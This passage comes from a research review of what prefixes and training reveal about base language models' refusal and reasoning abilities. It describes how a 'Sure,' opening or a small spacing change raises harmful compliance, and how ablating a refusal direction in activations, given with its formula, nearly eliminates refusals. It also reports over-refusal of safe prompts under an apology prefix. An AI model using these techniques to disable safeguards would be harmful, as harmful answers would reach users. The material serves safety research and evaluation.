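| "Sure," | 17.7 | 3.6 | 14.1 | 56.5 |

The opening "I'm sorry" produced the fewest harmful answers, but it also made the model refuse safe requests. The refusal rates on safe prompts show that the model was doing little to distinguish them from harmful ones. With the apology supplied, it refused to explain how to stop a Python process in seven of eight attempts, whereas without an opening it never refused. The classifier also read the supplied apology as part of the answer, which may have led it to label some answers as refusals.

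Even with the apology, the model still treated safe and unsafe prompts somewhat differently. It answered without a refusal on 10.9% of safe prompts and only 0.6% of unsafe ones.

The row with no opening is the best evidence about the model's default behaviour, because no part of a refusal was supplied. Olmo-3-7B still refused unsafe prompts about ten times as often as safe ones. Asked how to commit a massacre, it refused in all eight attempts. Results from a separate search for likely openings showed the same pattern, with "I'm sorry" ranking sixth on 100 unsafe prompts but missing from the top 20 on 100 harmless ones. The base model thus tends to begin with an apology in roughly the right cases.

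The opening with a paragraph break and "Okay" came from a search for ways to improve the model's math. It contains no refusal or warning, but it raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 56.3% to 81.9% and slightly lowered refusals of safe ones. This brought the base model closer to two aligned versions of Olmo-3-7B. In the examples Wang and colleagues give, the model first considers what the user is asking. It plans an explanation for the Python question and calls the massacre question serious and illegal.

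By the working criteria set out earlier, this short, fixed and neutral opening gives much stronger evidence that the capability is present than an apology does. However, 19% of the answers to safe prompts reached the 1,024-token limit, and some of these may have been cut off before it was clear whether the model would help.

### A change of punctuation and spacing

Two versions of "Okay" had opposite effects. To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues kept the word and the comma after it and changed only what came before. When a full stop and a paragraph break preceded "Okay", 0.2% of answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, compared with 42.4% when a single space did. The word was the same in both cases, so its meaning can't explain the difference.

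The answers averaged about 600 tokens after the paragraph break and 140 after the space. Wang and colleagues link the effects of openings to patterns in the training data, where the same word can begin different kinds of document.

This result weakens the case for calling the base model safe. A small formatting change that many users wouldn't notice turned mostly cautious answers into frequently harmful ones. If careful refusal counts as present in Olmo-3-7B, then so does a tendency to comply with dangerous requests, and the opening affects which one appears.

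The benefit of the maths opening also did not carry over to the other models the researchers tried, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. "Sure" and "I'm sorry" worked much as they did in Olmo, but the paragraph break followed by "Okay" made the Qwen base models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. The openings that helped the Qwen models with mathematics acted like "Sure", so an opening that makes a model reason more carefully about mathematics does not generally make it more careful with unsafe prompts.

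### Refusals that nobody supplied

Other base models also refuse some harmful requests without a refusal prefix. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They used templates that marked the user's and assistant's turns but supplied no refusal. With greedy decoding, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their aligned versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

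This result contradicted the common assumption, stated in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), that base models do not refuse harmful requests. The 48% figure suggests that alignment tuning made these models refuse more often but did not have to teach them from scratch which requests to refuse.

Refusal rates varied widely in later tests. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and reports that Llama-3-8B refused 48.0% of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.2% and Mistral-7B 15.6%. It does not report the base models' refusals of harmless requests alongside these, so the rates are weak evidence of whether the models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

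Chawla and colleagues found a larger difference between models. Without any prefix, Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 17.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. On JailbreakBench, Llama-3.1-8B refused 30% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, so it distinguished between them much less clearly than Olmo-3-7B did on XSTest.

Part of the variation comes from how researchers count refusals. Searching for standard phrases works less well for base models, which have not been trained to decline in fixed phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that a Gemma base model's unnecessary-refusal rate on XSTest was 0.4% when measured by phrases and 3.2% by a classifier. Templates and request sets also differ between experiments, so small differences in refusal rates mean little.

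### Turning refusal on and off

The researchers who found the 48% rate also changed the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They used a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded activations for 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average to get a list of numbers called the refusal direction, r. They calculated one r from each base model and another from its aligned version.

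To remove the direction from an activation c, they computed

c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. The term c · r̂ measures how far the activation points along the refusal direction, and the subtraction sets that part to zero. They did this at every layer and token. In a separate experiment, they added a multiple of r at a single layer to encourage refusals.

Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, both interventions worked with the direction from either the base or the aligned version, which suggests that alignment tuning strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

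Adding the direction also made the base models refuse harmless requests, as typing an apology at the start of the answer does. It is another way to induce refusal, but the evidence that the models distinguish harmful from harmless requests is still the gap between the 48% and 3% refusal rates without intervention.

LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Removing the direction barely changed the base model's refusals. In the aligned version, removing the aligned model's direction worked, but removing the base model's did not. The base model's refusals were often short and blunt, while the aligned version's were long and moralising. When steered with its own direction, the base model often claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Alignment tuning may have changed LLaMA 1 more than the other models, but LLaMA 1 was also less capable and sometimes only repeated the instruction.

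### Assistant text in the training data

Critics questioned whether the newer models should count as base models. Alibaba has said that the pre-training data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pre-training data to reduce unsafe text. By the time Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained, refusals from ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had also begun to spread across the web. Models like these could have learned to refuse from assistant refusals in their pre-training data, before any alignment tuning.

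Developers can also add such text deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset called RefuseWeb, which turns harmful web pages into conversations where one speaker declines a request and explains why. For variety, the speakers are often labeled with names or occupations, such as "student" and "teacher", instead of "User" and "Assistant". A model trained on this material would still be a base model by the usual definition, but its refusals would be little evidence of what models learn from ordinary web text.

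Olmo-3-7B's training data also contain refusals. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents containing paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI" from its pre-training and mid-training sources. They did not retrain the model without these documents, so it isn't clear how much of its 56.3% refusal rate depends on them.

The main evidence that a model can learn to refuse without text from ChatGPT comes from LLaMA 1, whose web data predate ChatGPT. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia-12B, whose public training data also predate ChatGPT, refused only 13% with a plain template and often produced nonsense. When the researchers added a description of a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming that it could not understand or perform the task. The researchers gave no refusal rate for harmless requests with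 these results, so Pythia's refusals may reflect general helplessness as much as caution.

One possible explanation for these early refusals is that people online often say they can't help because they don't know how. That would explain why the refusals are blunt and claim incompetence, but not why models refuse harmful requests so much more often than harmless ones.

Alternatively, the model may refuse because the template labels the speaker as an assistant, and assistants in ordinary writing decline criminal requests. A character labelled "henchman" might agree to them. This is the earlier objection about imitation, but the model still has to recognise which requests an assistant would turn down in order to imitate one accurately.

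### The form of refusal and the judgement behind it

Training experiments also suggest that learning how to refuse is different from learning when to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) split the answers used for safety training into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request was harmful. It found that the stock refusals made models rely on superficial features, so they could mistake "Where can I shoot a good photo?" for a dangerous question. Training only on the explanations reduced these mistakes while keeping safety at a similar level. The two also seem to be separate inside aligned models, as the title of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) indicates.

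Base models can clearly write refusals, since a few opening words are enough for them to complete one. Some can also partly distinguish which requests to refuse. Without a refusal prefix, Olmo-3-7B and the three models tested in 2024 refused harmful requests at least ten times as often as harmless ones. Olmo's result with the maths opening suggests it can distinguish more cases than it acts on by default.

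These base models do not handle unsafe prompts reliably. Olmo-3-7B gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of unsafe prompts with no prefix, and to more than half when the answer began with "Sure,". A refusal prefix reduces harmful answers by removing the model's choice of whether to refuse. It can therefore make individual answers safer, but it cannot show that the model would have made the right choice on its own.

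## Can two opening tokens bring out reasoning, and why?

Starting a base model's answer with two fixed tokens can nearly double its score on a standard maths test, matching the gain from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues showed this with Olmo-3-7B and found smaller gains in models such as Qwen3-14B. They then retrained Olmo-3-7B on edited text to find the source of the effect. Their results suggest that an opening works because the training data linked it to worked solutions. Some base models show no effect, and on the hardest problems reinforcement learning improved Olmo's results more than the opening did.

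### Finding an opening without an answer key

The work started from a pattern in Olmo's ordinary answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems that the model answered four times each. The prompt ends without a full stop, so the model usually begins by adding one. Its answers were right 71.6% of the time when a paragraph break followed the full stop, but only 24.8% of the time when a single new line did.

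To test whether the opening caused this difference, the researchers supplied it themselves. They chose one as follows:

1. A search program finds the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model is most likely to write, averaged over 30 training problems.
2. The model continues from each opening 16 times per problem.
3. The program computes the entropy of the 16 final answers, which is low when most of them agree.
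4. The program picks the opening with the lowest average entropy, after discarding any that leave too many responses without a final answer.

The search never uses the correct answers. It relies on agreement among the model's answers, which is a reasonable substitute because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, although a model can also make the same mistake every time. For Olmo-3-7B, the search chose a full stop and paragraph break followed by "Okay", which cut the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. The team later tested 500 openings against the answer key, and this one ranked eighth, about one point behind the best. For Qwen3-14B, the search chose "Alright" followed by a comma.

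The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B base | With opening | After RL | Qwen3-14B base | With opening | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
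| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On the harder competition problems, the opening recovers only part of Olmo's gain from reinforcement learning, about half on AIME 2024. That test has just 30 problems, but the recovery is also partial on AMC, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. Qwen shows no such gap, perhaps because its reinforcement learning was lighter. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen themselves for 300 steps, while the Allen Institute released the reinforcement-trained Olmo model.

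Arbitrary text of the same length doesn't help. With two random tokens at the start, Olmo scored between 27% and 42% on MATH-500. An explicit instruction helped Olmo less than "Okay". An existing prompt optimiser with access to the correct answers produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully.", which scored 67.0%. For Qwen, the optimiser produced a 64-token paragraph about method and checking, which scored 79.3%, seven points below "Alright". The researchers ran the optimiser only once per model, so a better instruction may exist.

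Either half of Olmo's opening works almost as well as the whole. The full stop and paragraph break alone scored 76.6%, and "Okay" after a space scored 74.9%. "Okay" ranks 542nd among the base model's possible first tokens in an answer, but after a paragraph break it was the top choice on every problem the team checked. Adding a random token after the break cut the score to between 33% and 47%. The break therefore seems to work mainly by leading to "Okay".

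### Length and position

The improvement doesn't seem to come simply from longer answers. Olmo's answers grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average with the opening, but with some other openings they were about twice as long again and Olmo still scored lower than with no opening. The researchers also cut the answers off at various lengths and counted only those that had already reached the right result. Olmo did better with the opening at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

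A model can also reach the same accuracy by spending the extra tokens on repeated answers. If Olmo answers each problem nine times without an opening, the most common answer is as accurate as a single answer that starts with "Okay", but this uses 6.7 times as many tokens. Qwen3-14B needs 18 answers. This is useful evidence that the ability is already in the model, because voting doesn't give the model any words.

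The opening helps only when it comes early. The model scored 69% to 71% on MATH-500 with "Okay" inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph. With "Okay" at the start of the third to sixth paragraph, it scored 23% to 30%, below the 38% it scored without the insertion.

### Reinforcement learning favours the same openings

The reinforcement learning in these experiments uses a method called GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of answers (16 here), and a program gives each one a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for an answer is its advantage:

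A = R − (average reward in the group)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Half of Olmo's right answers began with a paragraph break, compared with 14% of its wrong ones, so this kind of training should make that opening more common.

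Over 300 training steps, the probability of starting with the chosen opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B. The KL divergence between the models before and after training peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. Supplying the opening before any training gave Olmo the accuracy it otherwise reached after about 100 steps, and further training with the opening in place added little.

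A changed opening could still have come with better reasoning after it. To separate the two, the researchers let one version of Olmo-3-7B write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other write the rest:

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7 |
| Base | RL-trained | 43.7 |
| RL-trained | RL-trained | 75.1 |
| RL-trained | Base | 77.7 |

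Accuracy depends almost entirely on which model wrote the opening. Reinforcement learning changed the probability of the opening, p(c | x), but did little to improve what the model writes after a given opening. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the base model could already do the reasoning, at least for problems of this difficulty.

The team also produced the gain by editing a single matrix in the model's last layer. They used ten maths problems to calculate an edit that would make the model start its answers with the opening about 95% of the time. Accuracy rose nearly as much as it did when they typed the opening themselves, and the model's predictions on ordinary web text hardly changed.

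The gains from reinforcement learning also depended on the prompt. After training, the larger Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% with the prompt used in training but only 54.3% with another prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Starting the response to the second prompt with a paragraph break and "Okay" raised the score to 92.4%. Before reinforcement learning, the base model reached 91.5% on that prompt with the paragraph break alone. Training had evidently taught the model how to begin its response to one prompt, and much of that did not carry over to the other.

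### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning word

Olmo's mid-training data contain about 149,000 machine-written reasoning traces, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". To test whether this association causes the effect, Wang and colleagues repeated part of Olmo-3-7B's mid-training on 10 billion tokens and on two edited versions of the same data. In the renamed version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In the redirected version, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. All three runs used the same starting model, document order and random seed.

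These are the MATH-500 scores, in percent, with each word placed after a full stop and paragraph break:

| Opening word | Original data | Renamed | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Hmm | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

The scores are low because the training was a tenth of the usual length and the answers had a tighter token limit. When the team repeated the renaming with the full 100 billion tokens, the score with "Chicken" rose from 18.2% to 76.9%.

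One problem is to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10. After the opening word "Chicken", the model trained on the original data invents a puzzle about boxes of chicken nuggets and answers 18. The model trained on the renamed data continues with a comma, restates the problem and solves it. The word keeps its usual meaning elsewhere. For example, the same model completes "A chicken is a" with "bird".

"Okay" kept working after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data. The probability that the model would write it after the paragraph break fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million, yet supplying it still gave 38.3% accuracy. The model could therefore still reason after "Okay", even though it almost never produced that opening by default. The opening had already raised accuracy at the end of pre-training, which may explain why the effect survived.

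Redirecting "Okay" removed its effect. After that word, the redirected model wrote an unrelated question about solving an equation, followed by a short answer. The same weights scored 40.1% after "Chicken", so the model could still solve problems. Failure after one opening is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

The edits also raised the score without any opening, from 13.8% to 23.3% in the renamed version. The edited models started with "To" more often and "Answer" less often, though the team did not establish that this caused the rise. The rise is far too small to explain the 35-point gain for "Chicken". The same pattern appeared in SmolLM3-3B, where "Chicken" rose from 1.4% to 25.8% when reasoning traces made up a tenth of the training tokens.

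A similar edit worked for an instruction in the question. The team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10-billion-token mix. Accuracy with "Think duck duck goose" then rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, while accuracy with "Think step by step" went from 12.2% to 14.9%. A phrase unrelated to reasoning did as well as one that describes it. Some of the usual instruction's effect may come from the documents it appears in, though with scores this low, its meaning could still matter in stronger models.

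### A prefix as evidence about the document

These results make sense if an opening tells the model which kind of document it is continuing. Let d be a kind of document, such as a long worked solution or a bare answer. The probability of a continuation y after question x and opening c is then

p(y | x, c) = Σ p(d | x, c) p(y | x, c, d)

where the sum runs over the kinds of document. By Bayes' rule, the opening changes the odds of a worked solution as follows:

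new odds = old odds × p(c | x, worked solution) / p(c | x, anything else)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that only 1% of the texts that follow a maths problem are worked solutions, and that a worked solution is 1,000 times more likely than other text to begin with "Okay". Starting with "Okay" then raises the odds of a worked solution from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. If the model gets 80% of problems right when writing a worked solution and 30% otherwise, its accuracy rises from 30.5% to about 75% without it learning any new mathematics.

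The redirected data reduced the likelihood ratio by making "Okay" a common start for short questions too. With a ratio of 2 instead of 1,000, the probability of a worked solution would be only about 2%. The same reasoning explains why a late "Okay" fails. If three paragraphs of another kind of text have already lowered the chance of a worked solution to 1 in 100,000, a ratio of 1,000 raises it only to about 1%.

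The surrounding text can also change what a word indicates. In SmolLM3's training traces, "Okay" comes right after a marker that opens a block of reasoning. When the researchers redirected the word in other documents, it scored 2.4% after a paragraph break but 25.0% after the marker. A similar change may explain why the spacing before "Okay" reversed its effect in the safety test described earlier.

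Wang and colleagues looked for signs of document types inside the model. They recorded hidden states (the lists of numbers a layer computes for each token) at 48,496 points in 12,738 training documents. At regular intervals in Olmo's answers, they found the ten recorded states most similar to the current one and noted what kind of document each came from. When answers opened with "Chicken", 36% of these matches came from reasoning traces in the model trained on the original data, compared with 79% in the model trained on renamed data. The original model also had 79% when its answers opened with "Okay".

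The similarity to reasoning traces lasts only if the text that follows also fits a reasoning trace. When "Okay" begins a paragraph on a web page, 79% of the nearest states at that word come from reasoning traces, but only 5% do eight tokens later. In answers to maths problems, the share is still 77% after 255 tokens. We would expect this if the model kept revising an estimate of what kind of text it was processing, though a correlation can't show that it does.

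The opening also changes the style of the answer. After "Okay", 97% of answers contained a phrase about checking the work, compared with 5% after "To". Answers that began with "To" were shorter and more like textbook solutions, with 56.7% accuracy. "Problem" moved the hidden states towards training documents about how to reason, but accuracy was 6.3%. In one example, the model restated the task and listed the steps, but didn't carry them out.

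The formula describes how the model behaves and doesn't imply that it stores a list of document types. The model also can't be relying only on how often each word starts a trace, because "Hmm" begins just 13 of the 149,000 traces yet works about as well as "Okay". The model may have generalised from other places where people use such words while thinking aloud.

Developers can create these associations deliberately. Wang and colleagues compare their results with CTRL, a 2019 language model whose developers put labels such as "Wikipedia" in front of training documents so that users could later request that kind of text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) uses a similar method, conditional training, to discourage offensive or false text. The model learns to imitate web text given a score for how well the text fits human preferences, so a user can later ask for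 text with a good score. Korbak found that this produced models that were better aligned and harder to provoke into bad behaviour than those from the other pre-training methods he tested. A control token's effect depends on the documents it labelled in training, as it did for "Chicken" in the renamed data.

Korbak also describes alignment tuning in Bayesian terms, with the base model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. On this view, a prefix and alignment tuning both condition the same base model, but the prefix does it for one answer while tuning changes the weights.

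### Where the openings fall short

The team found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. With the main prompt, the scoring program could not find a result in 94% of the model's answers, and "Okay" raised accuracy only from 0.5% to 2.0%. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model reached 18.7% without an opening, and "Okay" lowered this to 15.3%. Other researchers have reported that reinforcement learning also does little for Llama, which fits the idea that both methods draw on abilities the model learned from its training data. The Llama results also show that the findings for Olmo do not apply to base models in general.

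Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematical text, wrote full solutions by default. The best opening raised its score by only two or three points, and "Okay" lowered it by three. Openings chosen using maths problems also lowered Qwen3's programming scores under one of the two prompts.

Wang and colleagues compare the openings with reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, but commercial developers usually combine several training stages, including fine-tuning on long solutions. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a version of the same model that went through a fuller process, scores 96.5% on MATH-500. The opening raises the base model's score from 42.2% to 77.9%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that multi-stage training may add capabilities that no opening brings out.

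Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that post-training does more than teach style. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples and found that performance P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. They then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of the Llama-3 models. Errors of format had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept declining as the training sets grew.

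The same study shows that judging answers by their style can mislead. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% and the maths copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time.

But steady improvement with more data does not prove the ability was missing. Two tokens raised Olmo's GSM8K score by 41 points, and a researcher who saw only a fine-tuned model with the same gain might have concluded that training had taught it to reason. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning or "learn to apply it effectively". Telling the two apart would require searching for a good opening at each training set size and checking whether fine-tuned models still scored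 higher.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, find that reasoning models differ from base models throughout an answer. They took answers from a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length and checked how often a small Qwen base model would have chosen a different token. The rate of disagreement fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose and stayed near 30%. Ordinary instruction-tuned models showed no later rise. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is "not as superficial as instruction-following".

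Training is a better explanation than the difference in size between the two models. Wang and colleagues compared a base model with the same model after a short run of reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek's model had learned from the long solutions of a stronger one. Size is unlikely to be the main cause, because a small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout.

The disagreement rate fell from about 40% at the start of a sentence to 15% within a few tokens, and the disagreements most often involved words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". "Wait" can determine whether the model checks its solution, even though it looks like a stylistic word. If reasoning depends on a series of such choices, a single opening may be enough to start it but not to sustain it on harder problems.

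### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning capacity?

Researchers often approach this question with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a problem with a 2% success rate is 99.4% likely to fall within 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used tests of maths, coding and visual reasoning to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given many. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. But they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's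 answers, could add new ways of reasoning.

A small example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. Its score on one attempt rises from 10% to 70%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model would still solve only seven.

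Other findings support the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects from abilities the base model already has. Wang and colleagues cite Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which improves base models' reasoning without further training by resampling answers according to their likelihood. They also cite Shao and colleagues (2026), who found that even random rewards can improve some models' reasoning, apparently by strengthening habits from pre-training.

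The paper's pass@k results are mixed. Unaided, Olmo-3-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 at least once in 16 attempts, so the opening and reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable on that test. On AIME 2024, it solved 51.9% unaided, 56.6% with the opening and 68.6% after reinforcement learning. The uncertainty is around eight points with only 30 problems, and more attempts might close the gap, but training may also have added some ability.

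Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model's lead at large k may therefore come partly from correct answers it reached by bad reasoning.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that an overall score hides gains and losses on individual problems during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Restricting training to a group of difficult problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on hard tests.

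A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 0.2%, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and it might well succeed in the next 256 without any training. The best comparison is therefore with a second set of samples from the untouched base model. By Li and Liu's definition, correct answers to such a problem lie in the tail of what the model can produce, and making them common would still count as elicitation.

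GRPO also has trouble with problems beyond the model's ability. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order of difficulty, might avoid this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that such training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base version.

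New abilities might also come from combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training a model on simple steps it can already do lets it build chains of reasoning that were previously missing. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time, the whole chain works about once in 1,000 attempts, but if each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chain works about 60% of the time. The practical difference is large, though whether it counts as a new capability or a more reliable use of existing ones is partly a matter of definition.

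There is also some evidence from inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are activation patterns that researchers can link to a recognisable behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthened reasoning features that the base model already had, but 13 other features had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end.

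*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on the task. Reinforcement learning makes a base model more consistent on tasks it can already do, and may produce something new on tasks near the edge of its ability. Similarly, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work indicating that, in many settings, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives the desired answers reasonable probability. Olmo's results are consistent with this view, since the opening matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500 but fell behind it on competition problems.

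### What "pre-existing" means

When researchers say that a base model could reason before reinforcement learning, they mean that it had learned to do so from earlier training data. Olmo-3's mid-training data include reasoning traces with solutions generated by Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron, all of which had been post-trained. Olmo-3 learned from these solutions by ordinary next-token prediction, and its developers still call the result a base model.

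Mid-training on such traces is a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues found can add new ways of reasoning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have added little to Olmo partly because Olmo had already learned from models trained with it. If so, the experiments with "Okay" are weak evidence that post-training in general teaches nothing new, since some of the behaviour that "Okay" brings out may have come from another company's post-training.

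Machine-written traces cannot explain all of the improvement from "Okay", because it already raised Olmo's accuracy before mid-training introduced them. Mid-training then widened the advantage. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues (2025), which traced models' mathematical answers to pre-training documents that demonstrate relevant solution methods. A base model can evidently learn some reasoning from ordinary documents, but the experiments don't show how well Olmo would reason after "Okay" if its developers had left the machine-written traces out of mid-training.

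## How much of the behaviour does the prefix supply?

A short opening fixed in advance contains almost no information about any particular question. It can set a style or decision shared across answers, but the base model must supply anything else it gets right. Words that an aligned model inserts during the answer can contribute far more, and much of the main reported gain from nudging disappears when the nudged model is compared with the small aligned model instead of the base model alone. Prefix experiments can also underestimate the base model's abilities, because it may fail a test only because of the test's format.

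### Counting the bits

One can treat a prefix as a message to the base model. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, and a word that the base model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits. The next three cases use round numbers for illustration.

If an experimenter tries 20 openings and uses the best one for a whole benchmark, the choice carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. Over 500 problems, that is less than a hundredth of a bit each, and the opening is the same for every problem. Wang and colleagues searched for openings in roughly this way.

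Picking the best of 20 openings can still overstate the result, since the best score may be partly luck. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all 20 openings at once, implies with 95% confidence that every score on 500 independent problems is within about 8 points of its true value. Olmo-3-7B's gain on MATH-500 was far larger, at 36 points.

Luck has more room when the experimenter searches every possible prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, compare the share of test questions on which a prompt works with the share on which it would work in general. For all prompts of up to L tokens, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most

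[√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))] / √N

where T is the size of the vocabulary and N the number of questions. With two-token prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000, it takes about 88,000 questions to guarantee a difference below five points with 95% confidence. This is a worst case, and real searches try far fewer prompts. But the worst case can happen. For a specially built transformer, a prompt whose length is proportional to the number of questions can work on all of them and almost nowhere else.

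In the second case, an experimenter has 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, and types "I'm sorry" at the start of the answer only for the harmful ones. This choice conveys about 0.99 bits per request, or 446 bits for the whole set. The apology is short, but choosing when to type it is the entire decision that a refusal test should measure, so a base model that could not tell the two kinds of request apart would get a perfect score. Typing the apology every time would convey nothing about individual requests.

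In the third case, a small aligned model reads the question and inserts 20 words into a 200-token answer. The base model had given each word a probability of 1/16, so each carries 4 bits and together they carry 80. If the answer to a maths problem is a whole number below 1,000, it takes only about 10 bits, so the inserted words could encode it about eight times.

Fei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other families, so any token at an insertion point carries at least 1.3 bits for Llama-2 and 1.7 bits for the others. The positions of the insertion points carry no information, because the base model's own uncertainty determines them.

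These counts are upper limits on how much the words could help, and the real help may be much smaller. A base model may give "Great," a low probability even if the word carries no information about the problem. If half of all nudged answers open with "Great,", the word gives one bit of information to a reader who knows how aligned models write, and that bit may be about tone. However, the count of 20 words leaves out the ending, which the small model writes. In a maths test, the ending may contain the number that is graded, though the small model can often copy it from the working above.

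### Comparing nudging with the small aligned model

The large base model alone is a poor baseline for nudging because the nudged pair also contains a model that can already follow instructions. The scores that Fei and colleagues report allow a fairer comparison. These are the average gains of the nudged pair over 11 tests, in percentage points:

| Family | Over the large base model | Over the small aligned model | Over the better of the two on each test |
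|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 24.1 | 15.4 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2 | 57.9 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| OLMo | 11.9 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Gemma-2's gain shrinks the most, from 57.9 points to 14.6, when measured against the small aligned model, which already averaged 55.7% alone. About half of the remaining gain comes from the last-letter puzzle, where formatting may explain some of the improvement. On the other ten tests, the pair beat the small aligned model by 7.9 points on average, though it gained nothing on MultiArith and lost 0.2 points on a test of common sense.

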